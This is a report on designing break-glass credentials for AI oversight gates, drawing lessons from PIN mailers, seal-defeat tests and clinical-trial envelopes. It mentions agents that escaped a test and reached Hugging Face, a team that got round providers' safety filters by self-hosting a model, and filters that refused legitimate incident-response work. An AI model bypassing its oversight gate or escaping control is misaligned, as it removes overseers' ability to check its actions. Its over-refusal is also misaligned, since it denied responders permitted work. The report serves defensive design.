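# Break-glass emergency credentials for governed AI systems: sealed envelopes, deliberate friction and audit trails

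## What a break-glass credential is and when a governed AI system needs one

A break-glass credential is a secret that an organisation prepares in advance so that a person can bypass a security control in an emergency. Hospitals use one kind to open patient records, and cloud operators use another to reach their own servers when the usual login fails. Companies that let AI agents change live systems have reason to want a third kind. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that act on their own towards complex goals with only limited human oversight. A careful company checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect, and its staff may need to bypass that check if it breaks.

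Suppose a payments company uses such agents to fix server faults. A second AI model reviews every change an agent proposes, and an engineer also reviews the risky ones. One night the reviewing model runs out of memory and stops responding, so the system blocks all changes, as its designers intended. Card payments then start failing because of a bad configuration file. An agent finds the faulty line and proposes a correct repair, which sits in a queue. The engineer on call can see that the repair is correct but has no way to let it through.

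*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a working prototype of a gateway that checks each request an agent makes to use a software tool. Its designers made the respectable choice to have it fail closed, which means it blocks everything when the check breaks, rather than fail open, which would let everything through. One layer of the check runs on a language model, and no route through the gateway skips that layer. If the model has not loaded, has exhausted its cache or has deadlocked, the gateway denies all tool calls across the whole system until the model recovers.

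The payments platform is a governed AI system, meaning an AI system whose consequential actions must pass a check that the system does not control. The component that allows or blocks an action is called the oversight gate, and it may be a policy check, an automated reviewer or a human approval. The engineer lacks a break-glass credential for that gate. If an agent could read such a credential, it could bypass the gate whenever it chose, and the check would no longer be outside the system's control. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore puts break-glass access on a separate path that agents cannot reach.

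The name comes from fire alarms. Forcepoint's *In Case of Emergency*, a security vendor's explainer, traces it to manual alarms with a pane that the user had to break first, which was meant to prevent accidental activation. Invention & Technology's *False Alarms* gives a different purpose for the alarm box that Loudoun and Frank Campbell patented in 1906. Users had to break a piece of glass before pulling the handle, and the noise would attract bystanders, which was meant to deter pranksters. The Campbells' purpose applies better to computing, because hardly anyone types a long password from a sealed envelope by accident, but someone might well do it hoping that nobody notices.

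### Stopping an AI system and bypassing its gate

Some people use "break-glass" to mean nearly the opposite. *Who Can Trigger Break-Glass (Level 2 or Above)*, an online operations guide for high-risk AI systems, uses the term for an emergency stop, a control that halts the AI system. It recommends that anyone from the second level of the oversight hierarchy upwards be able to halt the system without senior approval or fear of reprisal, because the person closest to the system will probably notice harm first and delay may add to it. This advice is sensible for an emergency stop but would be reckless for a bypass, since it would let a large group of people send unchecked actions into a live system on their own judgement.

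A stop is more commonly called a "kill switch". *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) defines a kill switch as a safety device that immediately halts a system in operation, and groups it with factory stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. The EU AI Act similarly requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted in Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

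A stop should be easy to use and a bypass should take some effort, because mistakes with them have different consequences. If the payments company's engineer halts the agents unnecessarily, she loses some hours of their work and restarts them. If she uses the bypass to let a bad change through, it may delete records that nobody can restore. Perez's simplest example of a stop is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone can press without expertise or permission. Even that button carries a risk, because a sudden halt can injure riders. People may also fail to use a stop that is easy to use. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later.

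The term "override" causes similar confusion. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI-controlled robots, tests a "Human Override Interface" that is an approval step, not an override. This report calls such a step an oversight gate. The system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval when the interface was in place, and let every such request through without it. The experiment simulated the approvals at random, so it confirms that the gate blocks unapproved requests but does not show how well people would judge them. Any emergency procedure can be classified by what happens after someone invokes it. It is a stop if the AI system does less, and a bypass if an action goes ahead that the gate has not cleared.

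### Four situations

When something goes wrong, the engineer can bypass the gate, stop the AI system, or wait. Stopping the system is right when the harm comes from something it is doing. It achieves nothing when the harm comes from something not being done, such as a repair. In that case, the choice between bypassing the gate and waiting depends mostly on whether the gate will be working again before the damage becomes serious.

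In the first case, the gate is down. Most of the queue can wait, since very little of what agents do on a Sunday night is urgent. The stop has to keep working, though, and that takes planning. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take orders from a language model, fails closed for ordinary actions, even though this can make the robot less available. It therefore allows a handful of emergency actions that operators authorise in advance under a separate policy, including stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for human help. It does not let the controller carry out the language model's raw instruction merely because the checking component has crashed. The payments repair could never be on such a list, because nobody could have written it down beforehand. A bypass is the right answer for that one repair, after the engineer has read it.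 The case for a bypass is stronger still for a repair to the gate itself, if the platform's rules route that repair through the broken gate.

A gate can also run normally and make the wrong decision. Failing closed does not help here, and *Governed MCP* relies on other defences when a checking model returns a well-formed but mistaken probability. If the gate lets harmful actions through, operators can stop the system, but it is harder to deal with a gate that blocks an action people urgently need. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced a version of this problem in July 2026 while investigating an intruder, which Perez recounts was a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had escaped a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its responders wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real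 attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team switched to running GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are open to download, on its own machines.

Hugging Face bypassed a gate that belonged to other companies, and the account of the incident is the company's own. But the emergency was real, and its advice to others, to vet a self-hosted model and have it ready *before* an incident, follows the same logic as a sealed credential. For an organisation that owns its gate, the right answer is a bypass limited to the one blocked action, with a second opinion if there is time. Impatience is most easily mistaken for an emergency in this situation, because people in a hurry also tend to believe that the gate is wrong.

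In the third situation the gate works but nobody can sign in to it. Most companies run their logins through an identity provider, a central service that verifies each employee's identity. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives three ways to lose that service: an attacker compromises it, someone misconfigures it, or hostile traffic overwhelms it. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends an alternative way in for authorised administrators. For a governed AI system, this need only bypass the login. Once the engineer can reach the approval screen, she can approve the repair through the gate as usual. Bypassing the gate as well would give up more control than the emergency requires. If an attacker may have caused the login failure, stopping the agents should come first, since the attacker may be able to impersonate them too.

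An emergency access path must not depend on the system that failed. AWS's *Break glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes a path that meets this requirement for EKS, a service that manages clusters of servers. The operator sends a signed request, Amazon's own token service validates it, and the cluster's control plane checks the caller against a list it already holds. No step uses the customer's external directory, so the path still works when that directory fails. A recovery path that needs the system it is meant to recover has a circular dependency. Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for other sites, ran into this fault during its 2025 outages.

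Lastly, the people who approve may be asleep, on a plane, or gone. AWS's *Break glass access* includes the loss of an organisation's entire cloud or identity team among its reasons for emergency access. For the milder case, in which the usual administrator is unavailable and the action cannot wait, it recommends a highly restricted group who can step in. On an AI platform, waiting is usually right, and a deputy with ordinary approval rights is better than either waiting or a bypass. Holidays and night shifts are predictable, so a company that opens the envelope every time a manager is on leave has a staffing problem, and its staff are learning that the envelope is part of normal work. The bypass should remain for when the deputies do not answer either and customers are losing money.

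### Two errors that pull against each other

A bypass can fail through convenience use, when someone uses it without a genuine emergency, or through lockout, when nobody can use it in time during a genuine one. Boston had both problems with its street fire alarms, the first such system in America, which opened in 1852. William Channing, one of its inventors, wanted "abundant access to the Signal Apparatus" in a fire together with "a sufficient guarantee against its abuse". The city locked the boxes and left each key with a person or family nearby, and some firemen, watchmen and police also carried keys. A person reporting a fire had to find a policeman or ring a stranger's doorbell, and *Invention & Technology* points out that a building could burn down in the meantime. Boston Fire History's *Fire Alarm Hardware* dates the locked boxes to the 1850s through the 1870s, after which the city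 replaced the lock with a hook that anyone could pull. False alarms remained such a nuisance that in the 1970s Boston began removing boxes from the areas where they were most frequent.

The trade-off arises because people face the obstacle before anyone has established whether the emergency is real. A ten-minute delay on the payments company's credential would deter an engineer who just dislikes the review queue, but it would also make the credential useless in any emergency where the damage is done within nine minutes. Shortening the delay to one minute would let her act in time in most of those emergencies, but it would also deter fewer impatient engineers. Requiring a second keyholder or storing the credential in a distant safe creates the same trade-off.

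The relation is a tendency with exceptions. If a secret works only once, using it for convenience on Friday makes it unavailable in an emergency on Sunday, so preventing the unnecessary use also keeps the secret available when it is needed. An engineer who has been locked out by a slow procedure has a motive to keep a private copy of the secret, so adding obstacles may increase misuse. Measures that expose the user afterwards also avoid part of the trade-off, because they take almost no time from an honest person. But they can be so harsh that they deter legitimate use. In 1899 Thomas Yale patented an alarm that handcuffed whoever pulled it until a fireman came with the key, which gave law-abiding passers-by a strong reason not to report a fire.

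Designers have four elements to work with:

- A single-use secret works once, so that a copy left over from the last emergency is worthless.
- A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened the container, though it does not prevent opening.
- Friction is time, effort or exposure that the designer deliberately adds to the use of the bypass; dual control, a rule that two people must act together, is one form of it.
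- An audit trail records who used the bypass, when, why and for what.

### The formal statement in NIST SP 800-53

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the idea in general form in its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Control AC-3(10) is to "employ an audited override of automated access control mechanisms" under conditions, and by roles, that the organisation defines. The accompanying discussion gives two examples of when an override may be necessary: a threat to human life, and an event that threatens the organisation's ability to carry out critical missions or business functions. It restricts use to those circumstances.

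The control names only one of the four elements, the audit trail. It leaves the conditions and roles blank, and filling them in is most of the work. The payments company might write "the gate has been unavailable for ten minutes and customers cannot pay" for the conditions and "the engineer on call" for the roles. The catalogue also does not appear to require an override. *AC-3*, a page in csf.tools' online index of the controls, shows the plain access-enforcement control in the low, moderate and high baselines, without enhancements (10).

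Two neighbouring entries affect how a company would fill in the blanks. One has the system automatically remove or disable emergency accounts after a set period, rather than when an administrator finds it convenient. The other, on dual authorisation, recommends two-person approval to guard against insider threats, but NIST cautions organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Requiring a second signature would protect the payments company against a dishonest engineer, but at three on a Sunday morning an honest engineer would also have to reach someone else by phone before acting.

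## Printing and sealing a secret: bank PIN letters and tests of security seals

The payments company needs to keep its break-glass credential where its agents cannot read it, and a sealed envelope is an obvious candidate. Banks have long sent customers their PINs in sealed envelopes. Cryptomathic, a payment-security vendor with an interest in replacing the paper letter, says this is still the prevalent method. Such an envelope can fail if a copy of the secret survives outside it or if someone reads the contents without leaving a trace. The card industry has detailed rules about the copies, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether letters and seals show that someone has accessed what they protect.

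### How a bank prints a PIN that no employee sees

A bank generates the PIN in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that creates secrets and keeps them inside. *Host Security Module RG7000*, the manual for one such device, lists PIN generation among the device's functions and shows a typical installation with a dedicated printer for PIN letters and a secure area with limited access. The bank's main computer exchanges commands and responses with the module, so it can order a letter without handling the PIN in readable form.

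The printer then has to put the digits on paper without showing them to the person who loads it. Older impact printers strike a closed envelope, so that the digits appear only on a sheet inside. A laser printer cannot do this, so the makers of laser stationery hide the digits on the surface instead. Bond, Murdoch and Clulow explain in *Laser-printed PIN Mailer Vulnerability Report* that the printer renders the PIN in a special font of fine dots on a plastic patch, and a masking pattern underneath makes the digits very hard to pick out. The customer peels or scratches the pattern away to read them. Quipu, a card-services provider, claims in its product description *PIN Printing in Envelopes* that nobody can read the contents without damaging the paper.

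The bank posts the PIN separately from the card, so a thief who intercepts one letter does not get both. The back of the PIN letter usually has instructions for recognising tampering. A customer whose letter arrives damaged should ask for a new PIN, and the bank then cancels the old one.

A break-glass envelope lacks some of this protection. A stolen PIN is useless without its card, but a break-glass password may be enough on its own. The customer also opens a PIN letter soon after it arrives, so nobody has to arrange for it to be inspected. The payments company hopes never to need its envelope, which could sit in a safe for a year without anyone looking at it.

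### Copies outside the envelope

Sealing an envelope protects only the copy inside it. Other copies can remain in several places:

- A print queue may hold the document until the printer is free, and some queues keep it afterwards so that people can reprint it.
- The printer may have its own memory, which can retain recent jobs.
- A camera may capture the page, whether it is a security camera above the printer or a phone in someone's hand.
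- The person at the printer can read the page before sealing it, and then remember it or write it down.

The print queue needs particular attention at a company that runs AI agents, because an agent that can't open an envelope in a safe might still be able to read the queue if it has broad access to the company's servers.

Banks face a similar problem when they print cryptographic keys. They divide each key into components and give each component to a different custodian. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for the payment-card industry, covers the printing in requirement 6-3. According to the text reproduced in Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*, staff must print each component inside a concealing mailer or seal it immediately afterwards. The printer must be used only for this purpose, have no network connection, and be kept in a secure room under dual control.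 The requirement does not cover queues or printer memory, but a local, single-purpose printer has no shared queue, and few people have physical access to its memory.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Modifications to PCI PIN Security Requirements* (2018) bars staff from generating keys on a multi-purpose computer if the readable secret would appear in its unprotected memory, another place where a copy can remain. An administrator who creates the break-glass password on her everyday laptop would take this risk before printing anything.

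Rules about who and what may enter the printing room can make it harder to photograph or copy a secret. PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Card Production* (2013) bans phones and cameras from the areas where companies personalise and mail cards, and requires an alarm if fewer than two people are present for more than a minute. A second person makes it harder to copy a page unobserved, although two people can still collude. Splitting the secret adds further protection. Nexus' *Print PIN/PUK letters in Certificate Manager*, the documentation for a credential-management product, requires two independent officers to print letters that contain split PINs. The payments company could do the same if it accepts that dual control would cause delay in an emergency.

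A company can also set its system to print a secret only once. This stops an employee from ordering a second copy later, but the company must create a new secret if it loses the envelope. The setting doesn't protect against copies made during the first printing. A secret that *works* only once has a similar limit, because each copy is as good as the original until someone uses one. If an engineer uses a copy, the envelope stays sealed and passes inspection. Whoever opens it in the next emergency finds a password that no longer works, unless the server raised an alarm and someone replaced the password.

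### The Cambridge study of PIN letters

Someone may also be able to read a sealed letter without opening it. The Register's *The GIMP threatens PIN number security* (2005) reports that Mike Bond of the University of Cambridge became suspicious when he received a new PIN printed so poorly that he could read it with the naked eye. He, Steven Murdoch and Jolyon Clulow then examined the three main kinds of laser-printed stationery: Hydalam, PINTAB and Scratch Code. Their samples included letters from Halifax, Smile and Barclays, and one from Nominet UK, which runs Britain's domain names.

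Researchers could read the PIN without visible tampering on every kind of bank PIN letter in use that they examined. Some letters could be read with good eyesight alone. In an informal trial, some people read all the digits correctly, others came close, and others could not read them at all. Coming close was often enough, because a cash machine typically allows three attempts and a thief could use them to settle a doubtful digit. When eyesight was not enough, ordinary office equipment and free software were sufficient.

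The report does not give the number of letters the team examined, so "every kind" does not give a success rate. It covers only laser-printed letters, and it shows that they could be read without damage, not that criminals were doing so. Cox, in *Print plays down threat of PIN hackers*, quotes Terrye Jones, whose firm printed Hydalam letters for Lloyds TSB and HSBC, as doubting that much fraud happened this way. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but nothing in the study contradicts her. The finding matters for break-glass envelopes even if no customer ever lost money, because these letters were meant to be impossible to read without damage. An inspector who found one intact after someone had read it would have wrongly concluded that it was unread.

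The team sent its first version to manufacturers and banks in November 2004 and delayed publication by nine months to give them time to work on better stationery. By August 2005 the manufacturers had new products that dealt with the problems "to varying degrees", according to a researcher's website quoted in *Tamper-Evident Paper Mailings* (Schneier, 2005).

British banks now have a test scheme for these letters. Reding (2022), in *PIN Mailer Security Guide*, traces its tests to a standard that APACS, an earlier payments body, developed. Smithers' *PIN Mailer Security Guide* (2025), from the laboratory that now runs the scheme, requires letters only to resist unskilled attackers with equipment that typically costs less than £100. An untrained person should need up to twenty minutes to perfect an attack. The laboratory refuses approval if the PIN is clearly visible in low-angle daylight, a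 fault similar to one that the Cambridge team reported.

A printing service's approval covers a particular combination of stationery and printer, and the service must renew it every year. The Cambridge results suggest why the combination matters, since too much toner or too coarse a font could make a PIN legible to the naked eye. A company that runs approved stationery through its own office printer is using an untested combination. It could at least print a dummy password and ask a few colleagues to try to read it while it is still sealed.

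### How quickly people can defeat a seal

Most companies would put an ordinary printed page in an opaque envelope or a numbered plastic bag and rely on the seal to show whether anyone had opened it. Roger Johnston and his colleagues, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory, spent years testing such seals. They counted a seal as defeated if they could reach the contents without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would detect.

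*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reports Johnston and Garcia's tests of 94 seal designs in the 1990s, including 28 adhesive tapes and 3 electronic seals. They defeated all of them with tools that one person could carry. A practised person needed 4.3 minutes on average, with a range from 3 seconds to just over two hours. The average attack cost $56 and the cheapest cost 15 cents. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only about one second to the time needed to defeat it.

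Later rounds gave the same result. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, demonstrated 289 attacks on 198 additional seals, and at least one worked quickly on each seal. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) covers 244 designs that the team had studied in detail, nearly a fifth of which had a role in nuclear safeguards. (The totals presumably overlap, since 94 and 198 add up to more than 244.) The median attack took 43 seconds and needed $5 worth of tools. Devising a successful attack took a median of 12 minutes.

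The times come from specialists who had practised, and an office worker with no preparation would be much slower and more likely to leave marks. They also depend on how people usually inspect each seal, because an attack only has to pass that inspection. Computerwoche's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices* quotes one specialist saying that most seals get "just kind of a once-over". The tests therefore measure inspectors as well as seals. Johnston and Garcia thought that, for many designs, security staff who knew the likely attacks and watched for them would detect far more.

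Experience alone does not seem to be enough to detect tampering, however. At a symposium in 2006, 71 tamper-detection experts examined tamper-evident packaging that a college student had tampered with by simple methods. Johnston and Warner report that their answers were statistically no better than guesses. The experts may have known other kinds of seal much better, but a company should still not assume that its security manager will recognise a reopened envelope on sight.

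Nobody appears to have repeated the survey on that scale since, so the evidence on current products is thinner. *New tamper-detecting seal is tough to fool* (2015) describes a design from Sandia National Laboratories, but the account is Sandia's own and the design's stated aim is only to "raise the bar". The newest test concerns bags that protect election material. The bag's tape tears visibly when someone removes it, and a unique number is printed in the adhesive layer to prevent substitution. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) nevertheless presents five possible ways to conceal that someone has opened the bag. The security conference SAINTCON also still runs hands-on sessions on bypassing seals, as advertised in *Tamper Evident*. A buyer therefore has no good reason to believe that the problem has gone away, although this evidence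 doesn't show that every modern seal is weak.

Johnston and Warner think conventional seals are vulnerable partly because they work by recording that someone has opened them, and an intruder can hide that record or fit a fresh seal. They propose "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from installation and delete it on opening, so an intruder would have to restore something he never knew. They list drawbacks including battery life, false alarms and extra work for users, and add that almost nobody is interested in better seals.

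### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

Johnston's team worked mostly on the seals themselves, while *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) examines what happens when ordinary officials use them. Most New Jersey counties had adopted an electronic voting machine that kept no paper record, and replacing one chip inside it could make it miscount votes. In a lawsuit over the machines, the state relied on seals as the main protection against this. Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, was an expert witness in the case and so hardly neutral, but he performed his main demonstration in front of the judge.

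He lists eight conditions that must all hold for numbered seals to protect effectively. The table compares them with what he found in the machines' first years of use, when the only seal was a plastic strap intended mainly for the cartridge that stored the votes.

| Condition | What Appel found |
|---|---|
| The seal is in place whenever an attacker has access | Poll workers removed it on election night, and the machines then stood in public places for days |
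| Nobody can reach the contents without defeating the seal | Appel removed the cover with one county's seal still in place |
| Removing and refitting the same seal leaves traces | He could defeat the seal in a few seconds |
| Substituting another seal leaves traces | The manufacturer appeared to reuse serial numbers |
| The owner keeps protected records of which seal is where | Officials could offer no testimony on how they kept any |
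| Someone inspects the seal and checks its number | Half of 50 sampled result forms lacked the seal's number |
| Inspectors have training | Poll workers had two hours' training, none of it specific to seals |
| Someone acts on anomalies | No county clerk refused to certify a result over missing numbers |

His observers also watched five polling places close in November 2008. About half the teams did not know what to do with the seals, and two left them on the floor.

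The state responded to criticism by changing the seals. It added three kinds to the existing strap for the November 2008 election. It abandoned all four when the other side's experts showed how to defeat them, and proposed a new set in December. In court, Appel removed and replaced every seal in that set in less than 45 minutes, including the 7 minutes the chip swap would have taken without seals. The judge wrote that most of the seals appeared unaltered to her untrained eye.

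The next plan put six kinds of seal in nine places. Johnston testified that he had never seen so many on one system and knew of at most three in high-security applications such as nuclear safeguards. He thought the extra seals reduced security, because inspectors could not give any of them proper attention. One of the new tapes was so delicate that the state's director of elections ruined nine in a row before he got a usable one. The tapes he applied had gaps that an inspector might have mistaken for tampering.

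In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a procedure for using its seals, with a training curriculum and standard records of serial numbers. The state missed the July deadline, and by September it still had not chosen the seals. Appel doubts even a good procedure would have been enough. He thinks seals can work on a container designed for them, for a limited time, against attackers with limited access, where the institution has good reason to report anomalies. An envelope in an office safe fits that description much better than a voting machine in a school gymnasium, as long as the company does not leave it there for years.

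### Inspecting the envelope

A company can learn whether a seal has been tampered with only if an honest person inspects it, checks its serial number against a record, and knows what tampering with that kind of seal looks like. *Security Printing and Seals*, a textbook chapter, opens with a remark by the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones: "A seal is only as good as the man in whose briefcase it's carried." *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), a paper on detecting intrusion into computers, includes an honest inspector in its definition of tamper evidence. Checking the payments company's envelope gives little assurance if the only person who ever does it is the engineer most likely to misuse the envelope.

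The serial number matters because the simplest way to hide an opening may be to replace the envelope with a new one. The record of the number has to be kept where the intruder cannot alter it. Under requirement 8-1 of the PCI rules, which Securitm also reproduces, banks that send key components in numbered packages must send the serial number separately and verify it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS PIN Technical FAQs* (2021) lists the minimum contents of a manual log: the date and time, the item, the purpose, the names and signatures of those involved, and the number of any tamper-evident package. The same fields would work in a log for a break-glass envelope.

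For the visual check, the company could keep two samples of the same envelope, one unopened and one deliberately opened and resealed. Johnston and Warner recommend this kind of hands-on training. Monthly inspections can leave a stolen password usable for weeks before anyone notices the broken seal.

The company also has to decide in advance what to do when a check fails. The cautious response is to assume that someone has read the secret and replace it. But a malicious person can exploit this by tearing the seals just to cast doubt on what they protect, as Appel noticed in elections. If the payments company finds a torn envelope, cancels its only credential and takes two days to make another, an emergency in those two days will leave it locked out. It needs a quick replacement procedure or a second envelope stored elsewhere.

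### How strong the seal needs to be

Johnston's team still sees value in seals despite its results. Its list of common myths, reproduced in DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it*, includes the claim that seals have no security value because people can defeat them all. Johnston (2006) argues in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that no single seal is best, because the right choice depends on the adversaries, consequences and staff involved. In Appel's example, a simple strap may be enough to remind a well-intentioned nurse not to open a bin of used syringes, but useless against someone who means to steal an election.

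Convenience use is mostly a problem of the first kind. The impatient engineer wants to skip a review that might take half an hour. To open the envelope secretly, she would have to obtain materials, practise on spare envelopes and accept that discovery would now look like deliberate deception. Few people would do that to save half an hour, so a cheap numbered envelope should deter most of them if they know that someone checks it. This is plausible, but none of these seal tests used hurried colleagues as the attackers. The argument also does not apply to a thief who wants to send malicious changes through the payments platform and has time to prepare. To stop that person, the company needs a good safe and an alarm on the server whenever anyone uses the credential.

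Even a perfect seal would not stop the engineer from opening the envelope openly and calling an ordinary delay an emergency. Only a review of the reason she gave can deal with that, which is also why clinical trials that used sealed envelopes needed more than intact envelopes. The company also needs a single-use secret, because a seal cannot stop her from using a copy she kept from an earlier, legitimate opening.

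## Sealed envelopes in clinical trials

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting which treatment. A doctor who knew might treat a patient differently or judge the results more favourably. Sometimes, though, a doctor urgently needs to know what a patient was given. Norfolk and Norwich University Hospitals' *SOP 835 Clinical Data Management System* gives the examples of a patient who has had an adverse reaction and a patient's child who has taken the medicine. The doctor then breaks the code for that patient, which means looking up the treatment before the trial has ended. Trial organisers have traditionally kept this information in a sealed envelope. They have had to decide who may open it, what that person must write down and who checks afterwards. The payments company would have to decide the same things for its own envelope.

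### The code-break envelope, step by step

Ristow, Hofele and colleagues (2021), in *APOS*, set out a typical arrangement. Their trial asks whether patients need antibiotics after corrective jaw surgery, and it plans to enrol 1,420 of them at 14 centres in Germany. The envelope works as follows:

1. The hospital pharmacy prepares a patient's infusions and sends the investigator a sealed envelope for that patient, with a note inside of what the infusions contain.
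2. The investigator opens it only if it is medically imperative to know, and contacts the trial's coordinating investigator first whenever possible.
3. Whoever opens it records the date and the reasons on the envelope, in the patient's medical record and in the trial database.
4. At the end of the trial the investigator leaves the remaining envelopes sealed, and a monitor, who checks how each site has run the trial, collects them all.

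*Effects of Shuhe granules on chronic pain in patients with rheumatoid arthritis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version. The envelopes are opaque brown paper and carry a warning not to open them unless necessary. The principal investigator and the monitor must first agree that opening is justified, a form of dual control. Whoever opens an envelope also writes down a name and the exact time. Ristow and colleagues let a lone doctor go ahead if nobody answers the phone, but Yu and colleagues make no such exception for the envelope. Yu and colleagues also provide an online route that needs approval from only one authorised physician.

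Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, quoted in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the investigator should promptly document any premature unblinding and explain it to the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial.

*Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)*, a 2025 protocol, follows the same guideline in requiring a coding system that allows rapid identification of the treatment in an emergency but does not permit "undetectable breaks of the blinding". Sealed envelopes meet this requirement only if someone eventually counts and inspects them, since otherwise a doctor could open one, say nothing and throw it away. Ristow and colleagues' trial is due to last 54 months, so an envelope opened in the first year might go unnoticed for more than three years unless the monitor checks the envelopes on earlier visits. *A double-blind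 randomised controlled investigation into the efficacy of Mirococept (APT070)* (Kassimatis, Qasem and colleagues, 2017) describes a kidney-transplant trial with earlier checks. The trial enrols patients in groups of 80, and the trials office gathers all the code-break reports at the review after each group.

A simple break-glass password would lack two features of these envelopes. First, each envelope reveals one patient's treatment and leaves the rest of the trial blind, whereas a password that switches off a whole oversight gate is more like the complete list of treatments. Yu and colleagues would consider the blind invalid if that list got out. Second, they count a patient whose envelope is opened as a dropout and may exclude her from the analysis of whether the treatment works. An investigator who opens envelopes needlessly is therefore throwing away her own data, a loss with no equivalent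 for an engineer who skips a review queue.

### Evidence of cheating with allocation envelopes

Trials also use sealed envelopes to assign treatments, and most of the evidence of cheating comes from this use. Each time a patient joins, the doctor opens the next in a numbered series of allocation envelopes to learn which treatment the patient will get. The envelopes are supposed to stop anyone from knowing the next assignment before the patient has irrevocably joined. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, warns against confusing this concealment with blinding, which hides the treatment after the patient has joined.

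A doctor who can see what is in the next envelope can choose which patient gets it. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) cites Schulz's *Subverting randomisation in controlled trials* (1995) as reporting instances of doctors opening envelopes in advance or holding them up to a light. Those instances don't show how common this was. Kennedy and colleagues also cite a survey in which 16% of clinicians who had recruited patients for trials kept a log of past allocations to help them predict the next one, but a doctor can do that without touching an envelope.

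Torgerson also worked with Hewitt and others on a 2005 comparison of published trials. According to Kennedy and colleagues' summary, trials with less secure methods of assigning treatments, mainly sealed envelopes, had significantly smaller p-values than trials in which a third party assigned them. A smaller p-value means that chance is a less likely explanation for a result, so one would expect this pattern if doctors were steering healthier patients towards the treatment they favoured. But the comparison could not identify any particular case of cheating, and researchers who are careless about envelopes may be careless in other ways too.

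Kennedy and colleagues' own study does identify cases, in a mid-1990s hernia trial involving 28 clinicians at 23 centres in Britain and Ireland. The clinicians assigned the first 327 patients using numbered envelopes kept at their own hospitals. The organisers then switched to a central telephone line for another 327 patients, and clinicians had to give each patient's details before learning the treatment.

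The new operation was likely to need a longer general anaesthetic, so a clinician might well have wanted to spare older patients from it. In the envelope period, patients who got the new operation had a median age of 59, against 63 in the comparison group. The difference was much larger for three of the clinicians. One of them had 13 patients in each group, with median ages of 33 and 69, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. One surgeon's records showed that envelopes 3, 11 and 16 had never been used and that others had been used out of order. The trial office received the envelope number on a form for every patient, but the team seems to have plotted the numbers only after noticing the age differences. The team excluded the three clinicians' results from the final analysis.

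The age gap disappeared once the telephone line was in place, with medians of 59 and 57. But the new system took age into account when it assigned patients, so it would have tended to even out the ages whether or not anyone wanted to cheat. One of the three clinicians also recruited only four patients by telephone. These problems weaken the claim that a central system stopped the cheating, which depends on this comparison, but not the evidence of cheating in the envelope period. Kennedy and colleagues also mention another trial that clinicians subverted despite a telephone service, probably because the sequence was predictable.

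They recommend that trials stop using allocation envelopes unless there is no alternative, and that an independent third party handle any that remain. In 2016 about 11% of trials in four major medical journals still used envelopes, and organisers have since made them harder to read while sealed. *Oral nutritional supplements for older hip fracture patients at nutritional risk (NUTRI-MUSCLES)*, published in January 2026, used 130 envelopes, with the slips wrapped in aluminium foil to stop anyone reading them under bright light, and kept the envelopes in a locked room.

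### What carries over to emergency envelopes

An allocation envelope is easier to abuse unnoticed, because doctors open one for every new patient and an extra opening can pass for a routine one. Nobody should open a code-break envelope in the ordinary course of a trial, so a torn one immediately calls for an explanation. But both kinds have the same physical weaknesses, and a code-break envelope that someone has read by holding it up to a lamp will still look intact at the final count.

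The motive for misuse may be the closest parallel between sealed envelopes and break-glass credentials. *Planning a clinical research study*, a 2007 article, describes junior doctors who held allocation envelopes up to bright light late at night because one of the treatments was more involved and they wanted to avoid bothering their seniors with it. They had no stake in the trial's result and were just trying to get through a shift. This is convenience use, and the payments company's impatient engineer has much the same motive.

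In *A multicentre, double-blind, randomised, controlled, parallel-group study*, a 2013 trial run from Bogotá, staff could open an envelope only after writing the participant's name and other details on a list, which committed them to a patient before they saw the treatment. This precaution against early opening would be easy to copy for break-glass credentials. If an engineer has to log her name and reason before she breaks the seal, she can't open the envelope first and think of an emergency afterwards. She could still log a false reason, but someone else could then check it.

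### How often doctors break the code

There seems to be no published audit of how often doctors use emergency envelopes to break the code and how many of those breaks were justified. Hospitals do collect the data for one. For example, the request form of York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals (2025) has spaces for who asked, when and why, what staff did and the outcome. A few hundred of these forms could provide a useful audit.

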